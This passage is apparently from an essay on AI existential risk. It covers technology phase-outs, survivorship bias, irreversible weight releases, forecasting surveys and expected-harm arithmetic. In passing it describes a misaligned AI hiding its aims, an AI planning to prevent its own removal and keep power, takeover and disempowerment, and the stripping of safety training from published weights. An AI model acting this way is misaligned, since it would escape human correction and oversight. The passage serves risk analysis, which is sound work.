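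A harmful product is also easier to phase out if only a few producers have to agree and they have something else to sell. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* explains that once DuPont accepted a phase-out, the rest of the industry could follow. DuPont had identified a substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that having a substitute mattered more than public pressure, since Americans in a poll soon after the treaty ranked ozone only 14th among 28 environmental problems. But the threat of regulation was one reason companies looked for substitutes at all, so neither technology nor political pressure clearly deserves the main credit. DuPont's substitute also turned out to be a powerful greenhouse gas,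 and in 2016 governments agreed to cut back on that family of chemicals too.

A substitute may not be enough to end a harmful practice if somebody gains by continuing it. Chemists in the 1920s knew that ethanol could do the same job in petrol as lead, but the lead additive was cheap and its makers could patent it. Eighty years later, UNEP still had to overcome resistance from oil dealers and lead producers. In the United States, carmakers' commercial interests helped to end leaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalytic converters they began fitting widely in the 1970s to meet pollution limits. The European Environment Agency concludes from its 14 case studies that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information.

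### How far the record applies to AI

No technology has yet ended civilisation, and people have stopped many of the harms that technologies caused, often despite decades of delay, poor information and opposition from powerful companies. This is a reason for optimism about AI, because it means a society can respond badly to a danger and still have time to correct itself.

By the same tests, AI looks more like carbon dioxide than CFCs in most respects. A stored model doesn't decay, AI's makers and users gain a great deal from continuing to make and use it, and nothing else does the same work. A misaligned AI might also hide its aims, so that harm would become visible only long after exposure, as with asbestos. AI does resemble CFCs in having few producers, with only a handful of companies making the most capable models.

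The technologies above did not act to prevent their own removal, though people sometimes tried to prevent it, as the lead industry did. Computer worms and invasive species are harder to remove because they spread by themselves. An AI that could plan might be even harder to remove, and if it took power, it might keep it permanently.

The record is also biased, because people can look back only on histories they survived. Suppose each powerful new technology has a one in 1,000 chance of ending civilisation in a safe world and a one in ten chance in a dangerous world. After 50 technologies, civilisation survives in about 95 per cent of safe worlds and about 0.5 per cent of dangerous ones. Historians in the surviving worlds of both kinds would find that none of the 50 technologies had been fatal.

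Philosophers disagree about what those historians should conclude. If the historians began by thinking the two kinds of world equally likely and treat their survival as ordinary evidence, the odds that their world is safe become about 185 to one. On another view, the odds stay even, because nobody could have observed anything except survival. The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad counts against the second view. If 50 marksmen all miss, the prisoner has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he couldn't have observed any other outcome.

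Surviving a technology is probably some evidence that it is safe, but near misses have to count too, and survivors can observe those. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. Counting nuclear weapons simply as another technology we survived leaves out this near miss.

### What 50 survived technologies would prove

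Even without the bias, a clean record proves less than people might expect. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, now called the rule of succession. Let *p* be the chance that any one technology is fatal, and suppose that at the start every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The chance of surviving *n* technologies in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so each survival makes high values of *p* less plausible. Averaging *p* over what remains gives the estimated chance that the next technology is fatal:

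∫*p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* ÷ ∫(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For *n* = 50, this is 1/52, or about 2 per cent. Few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. By the same reasoning, the chance that at least one of the next 50 technologies is fatal is 50/101, or almost exactly half. It would take a record of about 1,000 survived technologies to bring the estimate for the next one down to 0.1 per cent.

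These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Another common starting point, which gives more weight to values of *p* near 0 and 1, halves the estimate for *n* = 50 to about 1 per cent. The choice of which technologies to count matters more. Including inventions like bicycles and zips can make *n* as large as one likes, while counting only technologies that could plausibly end civilisation might leave just nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. With *n* = 2, the rule gives 25 per cent. Even that may be too low, since it is too early to say that people have survived either technology.

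The rule also assumes that nothing known beforehand makes one technology more or less dangerous than the others, which is plainly false of AI. Laplace applied his rule to whether the sun would rise tomorrow, and noted that anyone who understood why it rises should be far more confident than the count alone would justify. Understanding how AI could cause harm should likewise outweigh the count, though it could make people either more or less worried. The 2 per cent therefore shows only that 50 survivals would be too few to rule out a serious risk, and is not an estimate of the risk from AI.

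### Published model weights

Once an AI developer publishes a model's weights, it can't reverse the release, because anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and pass on copies. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Meta could ask websites to remove them, but it had no way to delete the copies people had already saved. In 2024 Runway took down its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, but other people's copies stayed online.

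A company that runs a model on its own computers can retrain it, add a filter or switch it off if it turns out to be dangerous. Once the weights are public, the company can do this only for its own copies. Users can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 researchers stripped the safety training from one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

Publishing a model's weights also spreads knowledge in an unusually complete form. The engineers who had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, lacked practical skill that nobody had written down. Someone who downloads a model needs only suitable computers to use its skills and doesn't have to understand how the developer produced it.

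Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but it does not necessarily lead to irreversible harm. Many developers have published weights, and nobody has traced a catastrophe to a published model. Researchers and small companies have benefited from these models, and Hugging Face needed one to investigate the break-in of July 2026. How much publication matters depends on what the model can do, including capabilities that users discover or add later. The developer has to judge this before publication, using whatever tests exist at the time.

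A company that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't recall them once they are published. Waiting is therefore useful whenever the company expects to learn more about the model, though people who would have used the model go without it in the meantime. Waiting protects little if the model is no more capable than others already in circulation. The case for delay is strongest for a model that can do something dangerous that no published model can yet do.

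## How expected harm divides between survivable and irreversible outcomes

Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so an unlikely disaster that kills billions can have greater expected harm than a likely one that kills thousands. Comparing survivable and irreversible AI disasters this way requires knowing how probable each kind is, how many people each would kill, and whether to count people not yet born.

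### Splitting existential risk in two

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki divide existential risk according to whether a catastrophe comes first:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + P(existential without catastrophe)

P(catastrophe) is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI over a period the forecaster chooses. *Q* is the chance that, after such a catastrophe, humanity avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Multiplying P(catastrophe) by 1 − *Q* gives the chance of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers.

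The last term covers permanent losses that can happen without a catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment, which may not kill anyone. Anyone who leaves it out assumes that such losses can't happen.

The equation follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for any values. The Sienickis don't estimate those values. They warn against calculating *Q* by multiplying the separate chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment. Multiplying them is valid only if the three outcomes are independent, and a single AI takeover could cause all of them. Survival alone doesn't count towards *Q*, because survivors might live under AI rule permanently.

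*Q* can fall even when both kinds of catastrophe become less likely. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent and *Q* is 80 per cent, so the chance of a survivable catastrophe is 8 per cent and the chance of an irreversible one is 2 per cent. If better defences prevent half of the survivable catastrophes and a quarter of the irreversible ones, those chances fall to 4 per cent and 1.5 per cent, and *Q* falls to 4/5.5, or about 73 per cent.

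### Forecasts that allow a comparison

Few forecasters have estimated both survivable and irreversible outcomes. The best-known exception is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics a year or two ahead. Participants worked in teams and could win prizes for persuasive reasoning.

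The organisers asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 10 per cent of humans within five years, and separately asked whether AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| By | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Ratio | Experts: catastrophe | Experts: extinction | Ratio |
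|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | 12% | 3% | 25% |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the two groups' ratios for that date are quite close. The groups disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about whether such a catastrophe would cause human extinction. Both ratios rise with time, perhaps because forecasters expect later AIs to be more capable.

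The superforecasters' estimates imply that an AI catastrophe is much more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. They gave a 4 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, nearly twice their figure for AI, but only a 0.074 per cent chance of extinction from nuclear weapons. The chance of extinction is therefore about 2 per cent of the chance of catastrophe for nuclear weapons, compared with 18 per cent for AI.

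A smaller project in April and May 2023 compared 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, with 11 people concerned about AI. Participants spent 25 to 100 hours reading, forecasting and arguing. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. By the end, the median sceptic gave this a 0.12 per cent chance by 2100 and the median concerned participant gave it 20 per cent.

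Hadshar also collects earlier estimates, some in pairs. Carlsmith's model of AIs that seek power against their developers' wishes has one step for damage of more than $1 trillion and a later one for existential catastrophe. The forecasting site Metaculus asked for the chance of AI killing more than 10 per cent of people and the chance of it killing more than 95 per cent. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked attendees at a 2008 Oxford conference for the chances of a superintelligent AI killing a billion people and of it causing extinction.

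| Forecasters | Wider outcome | Worst outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 | Over 60% of people die: 1% | Existential catastrophe: 0.12% | 12% |
| Carlsmith, by 2070 | Over $1 trillion in damage: 14% | Existential catastrophe: 5% | 36% |
| Metaculus, by 2100 | Over 10% of people die: 3.99% | Over 95% die: 1.9% | 48% |
| Concerned participants, 2023 | Over 60% of people die: 32% | Existential catastrophe: 20% | 63% |
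| Conference attendees, 2008 | A billion people die: 5% | Extinction: 5% | 100% |

The attendees' equal medians fit the view that misalignment failures would be either small or total. Carlsmith's ratio is higher than the tournament's even though $1 trillion is a much lower threshold than 800 million deaths. One likely reason is that Carlsmith considers only power-seeking AIs, whereas the tournament counts any catastrophe that AI causes, such as a war it helps to start.

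### Surveys that leave out half of the comparison

The most-quoted surveys don't allow this calculation. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. According to the EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion*, mean answers to similar questions ranged from 9 to 19.4 per cent. These figures cover more irreversible outcomes than the tournament's extinction question does, but the survey had no matching question about survivable catastrophes.

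*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. This unfamiliarity may explain part of the disagreement, though people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn those ideas.

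The forecasts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) come from a much larger exercise and look far more alarming. In late 2025, 272 experts made these forecasts, which underlie the MIT FutureTech heatmap. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. Dangerous AI capabilities came highest, at 21.5 per cent. The experts expected sensible, affordable precautions to reduce that to about 12 per cent.

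The tournament's experts had given AI catastrophe by 2030 only a 0.35 per cent chance. Most of the gap probably comes from the definitions. Saeri and colleagues' catastrophic level, the highest on the heatmap, begins at a million deaths but also includes losses of more than $100 billion, which a severe cyberattack could cause without killing anybody. The category can't be used to calculate *Q* because it combines financial losses that companies might recover within a few years with "authoritarian lock-in", which might last for ever.

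The newest forecasts come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a group of 339 experts whose forecasts mostly fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to kill more than 10 per cent of people within five years if progress is slow, and if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

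| By | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters put the chance at 70 per cent and the public at 35 per cent. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from AI errors in critical infrastructure.

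Progress in 2026 suggests giving the rapid column more weight than the panel might have given it. In a survey round that closed on 11 May, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already published a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

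These results change the estimated chance of a catastrophe but include no forecast of extinction, so they can't be used to update *Q*. Estimates of the chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe are even harder to find. Rosenberg and colleagues asked a related question about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450, but not everyone thought this would be bad, and participants weren't asked whether people could reverse it. In the 2026 panel, experts gave about a one in four chance that rapid AI progress would leave two more of the world's ten largest economies authoritarian by 2040. People have often overthrown authoritarian governments, so this isn't a forecast of permanent disempowerment either.

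### Why the ratios are fragile

The tournament's 18 and 25 per cent are probably too low to be estimates of 1 − *Q*, because they leave out every catastrophe that ends in permanent disempowerment or irreversible collapse with more than 5,000 survivors. In 2023, one of the concerned participants lowered a forecast of existential catastrophe partly by moving some of the probability to an AI takeover that would not meet the definition, without becoming any more confident that people would stay in charge.

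Dividing one median by another can also mislead. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1, 2 and 10 per cent, and the chance of extinction at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3 per cent. Dividing the median for extinction (0.3) by the median for catastrophe (2) gives 15 per cent. But the forecasters' individual ratios are 90, 5 and 3 per cent, so the median forecaster thinks only about one catastrophe in 20 would lead to extinction. The institute avoided this problem in 2026 by calculating each person's ratio when it measured how much of all catastrophic risk they attributed to AI. Nobody seems to have published the same calculation for extinction and catastrophe.

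The expert figures come from about 30 people, and a different selection might have answered quite differently. The tournament also scored participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. The ratio for 2100 was about 5 per cent among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, and 8 per cent among the top fifth of experts, a group of only five people. It is unclear whether people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate about AI.

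Track records don't yet show whether the experts or the superforecasters are more reliable on existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that people who did well on such questions were neither more nor less worried about existential risk. Both groups underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

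People also find very small probabilities hard to express. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, the typical estimate of extinction risk fell about a millionfold. Superforecasters have more practice with small numbers, but the ratio between their estimates of 0.38 and 2.13 per cent could still change a lot if they answered in a different format.

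### A worked division of expected deaths

Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent, *Q* is 0.8, and the chance of a permanent loss without any catastrophe is 1 per cent. Then

P(existential) = 10% × 0.2 + 1% = 3%

and the chance of a survivable catastrophe is 10% × 0.8 = 8%. Survivable catastrophes are more than twice as likely as irreversible outcomes.

Now suppose that a survivable catastrophe kills a billion people on average, and that all three points of existential risk are extinction, which kills 8.2 billion. The expected deaths are

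- survivable: 8% × 1 billion = 80 million
- irreversible: 3% × 8.2 billion = 246 million

If all three percentage points of irreversible risk are extinction, the irreversible tail therefore accounts for 246/326, or about 75 per cent, of expected deaths. But the point that comes without a catastrophe is more likely to be slow disempowerment. If only one point is extinction and the other two are disempowerment without deaths, the tail's share falls to 82/162, or about half. The chance of an irreversible outcome is 3 per cent in both cases.

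The average death toll of a survivable catastrophe matters about as much as *Q* does. If survivable catastrophes kill a billion people on average, the tournament's median forecasts for 2100 imply that extinction accounts for about 64 per cent of expected deaths for the superforecasters and 73 per cent for the experts. If they kill three billion, the shares fall to 37 and 48 per cent. These figures treat every catastrophe short of extinction as survivable. The tournament's forecasts don't indicate which average is closer to the truth, because the tournament counted any death toll above 10 per cent of the population as a catastrophe.

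Smaller disasters hardly affect these shares, even though forecasters think they are much more likely. The 2026 panel gave one such event a 62 per cent chance. If it killed 100,000 people, it would add 62,000 expected deaths, compared with 31 million from the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent chance of extinction. Preventing the smaller event might still be the better use of money if it is much easier.

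### Counting future generations

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. The second war kills only about 1 per cent more people than the first. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent future generations from existing.

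Bostrom and Ord build on this argument. In 2003 Bostrom calculated that, for someone who wants to maximise total welfare, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century at one in ten. He appeals to future welfare, but also thinks people owe it to earlier generations not to squander what they built.

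How much this changes the example depends on how many people would live in the future. At present birth rates and lifespans, a steady population of eight billion needs about 10 billion births a century. If humanity lasted as long as a typical mammal species, about a million years in all, about 80 trillion people would still be born. The table counts both the deaths extinction would cause and the future lives it would prevent, and it assumes that the population recovers fully after a survivable catastrophe.

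| Future people if extinction is avoided | Tail's share if all three points are extinction | Tail's share if one point is extinction and disempowerment counts for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None counted | 75% | 51% |
| 10 billion | 87% | 69% |
| 90 billion | 97% | 92% |
| 80 trillion | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With 80 trillion future people, survivable catastrophes account for almost none of the expected harm, even though each kills a billion people. Bostrom and Ord would also reject the last column's assumption, since they regard permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe in its own right. If people under AI rule lived comfortable lives that they valued, it would be odd to count those lives as lost. But someone who thinks the future's value depends on people shaping it would count most of that value as lost.

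The philosopher David Thorstad argues that estimates of this kind greatly exaggerate the length of the future. One objection, from the paper *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), starts with the assumption that people who worry about existential risk usually think it is high. Suppose every century carries the same risk *r*, and each century that humanity survives is worth *v*. The expected value of getting through this century, including everything that follows, is then *v*/*r*. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of getting through by *fr*, so the gain is

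*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of one century, whether the risk is 1 per cent or 50 per cent, because a higher risk leaves less of a future to save. Thorstad also points out that future centuries may contain fewer people if birth rates stay low.

The middle rows of the table apply this to the example. With a constant risk of 10 per cent a century, humanity can expect nine more centuries after this one, or about 90 billion people. With a risk of 50 per cent, it can expect one more century and 10 billion people. These figures are hundreds or thousands of times smaller than 80 trillion, which is a serious objection to spending almost without limit on preventing extinction. But the tail still accounts for most of the expected loss, so Thorstad's argument does much more to reduce the value of preventing existential catastrophe than to restore the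 relative importance of survivable catastrophes.

Ord answers that the risk won't stay constant. He thinks humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period because its power has grown faster than its wisdom, and that a society which survives could make itself much safer. If the risk falls close to zero within a few centuries, the long future matters again in the calculation. Thorstad replies that people need good reasons to expect such a large and lasting fall, because new technology keeps creating new dangers. Well-aligned AI might be such a reason, since it could help people guard against other threats, but nobody has shown that it would keep the risk low for thousands of years.

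### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley think that governments should set this dispute aside. They object that the argument from future generations implies that people should make extreme sacrifices to reduce existential risk, which a democratic government can't ask of its citizens. But they argue that the kind of cost-benefit analysis officials already use for road safety justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now.

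*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) makes a similar case with numbers. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person. If the danger is spread over 20 years, that could justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

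In most of the scenarios Jones models, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce AI's existential risk is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. The recommended share depends heavily on the assumptions. Klement reports in *Preventing the Terminator scenario* that it drops to 5.9 per cent if precautions cut the risk by a fifth instead of a half, and rises to 29.5 per cent if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren. Lashkari (2023) called an earlier version of Jones's paper bold in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, but noted the huge uncertainty about its inputs.

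Shulman and Thornley's approach gives irreversibility no special weight. A 1 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of losing a tenth of the population both give each person a 1 per cent risk of death, so they justify the same spending. In the worked example, the average risk of death is about 4 per cent if all three points are extinction risk and 2 per cent if only one is. A government that followed this approach would therefore place considerable value on vaccines, food stocks and backup power, which save lives in survivable catastrophes. Someone who gave full weight to 80 trillion future people would value these mainly for their effect on the chance of permanent loss.

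### Whether surviving one disaster makes the next more dangerous

A survivable disaster can also change the chance of an irreversible one later. Suppose it kills a billion people and raises the survivors' risk of extinction by 5 percentage points. If the population later returns to 8.2 billion, the added risk amounts to 410 million expected deaths, less than half of the original toll. If 90 billion future people count as well, it amounts to an expected loss of about 4.9 billion lives, nearly five times the toll. If the disaster instead lowered the risk by 5 points, the expected loss would fall by the same amounts. So the more weight people give to future generations, the more they need to know about a disaster's after-effects.

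The main reason to expect a fall is that people learn and respond. Some of the 2026 panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of the population. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 killed very few people, and within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct line between their leaders and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

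Larger disasters can damage people's ability to respond. The Sienickis describe a loop in which failed communications keep emergency teams from coordinating, which in turn delays repairs to the communications. A society may still have the equipment and expertise it needs but be unable to bring them together. Disasters can also set off races. The United States developed an atomic bomb during the Second World War because it feared Germany would build one first, and the war's destruction did not prevent an arms race afterwards.

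In 2023, the median concerned participant thought that a declared war between major powers, starting by 2030 and lasting at least a year, would raise the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 from 25 to 40 per cent. Participants didn't have to say why, but governments at war would have strong reasons to deploy powerful AI early and little reason to cooperate on safety.

The same project asked the sceptics about escalating warning shots, defined as two events by 2030 in which AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people. The median sceptic gave this only a 0.2 per cent chance of happening, but would raise their estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent if it did. The sceptics had assumed that AIs would be weak or well controlled, and such events would show that they were wrong, so the increase doesn't mean that they expected the deaths themselves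 to cause later danger.

A disaster can make forecasters more worried even while it makes the world safer. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that AI is dangerous. A warning disaster is 50 per cent likely if AI is dangerous and 0.5 per cent likely if it is safe. Dangerous AI has a 5 per cent chance of later causing an existential catastrophe, but a disaster prompts precautions that halve this. Before any disaster, a forecaster should put the overall risk of existential catastrophe at about 0.08 per cent. After one, the forecaster should put the chance that AI is dangerous at 67 per cent and the overall risk at about 1.7 per cent, even with the precautions.

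To measure the causal effect of a disaster, researchers would have to compare equally dangerous worlds, only some of which then suffered one. No such comparison exists for AI. The size of the disaster probably matters most. One that kills a few hundred people can alarm governments without weakening them. One that kills a billion would give the survivors an overwhelming reason to act, but it might also destroy the institutions they would need to do so.

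People can also respond to AI risk before anyone dies. Three of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the 2023 project because policymakers and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models. The suspension shows that a government can act against a leading AI product before a catastrophe, although restricting who can use a model doesn't make the model itself safer.
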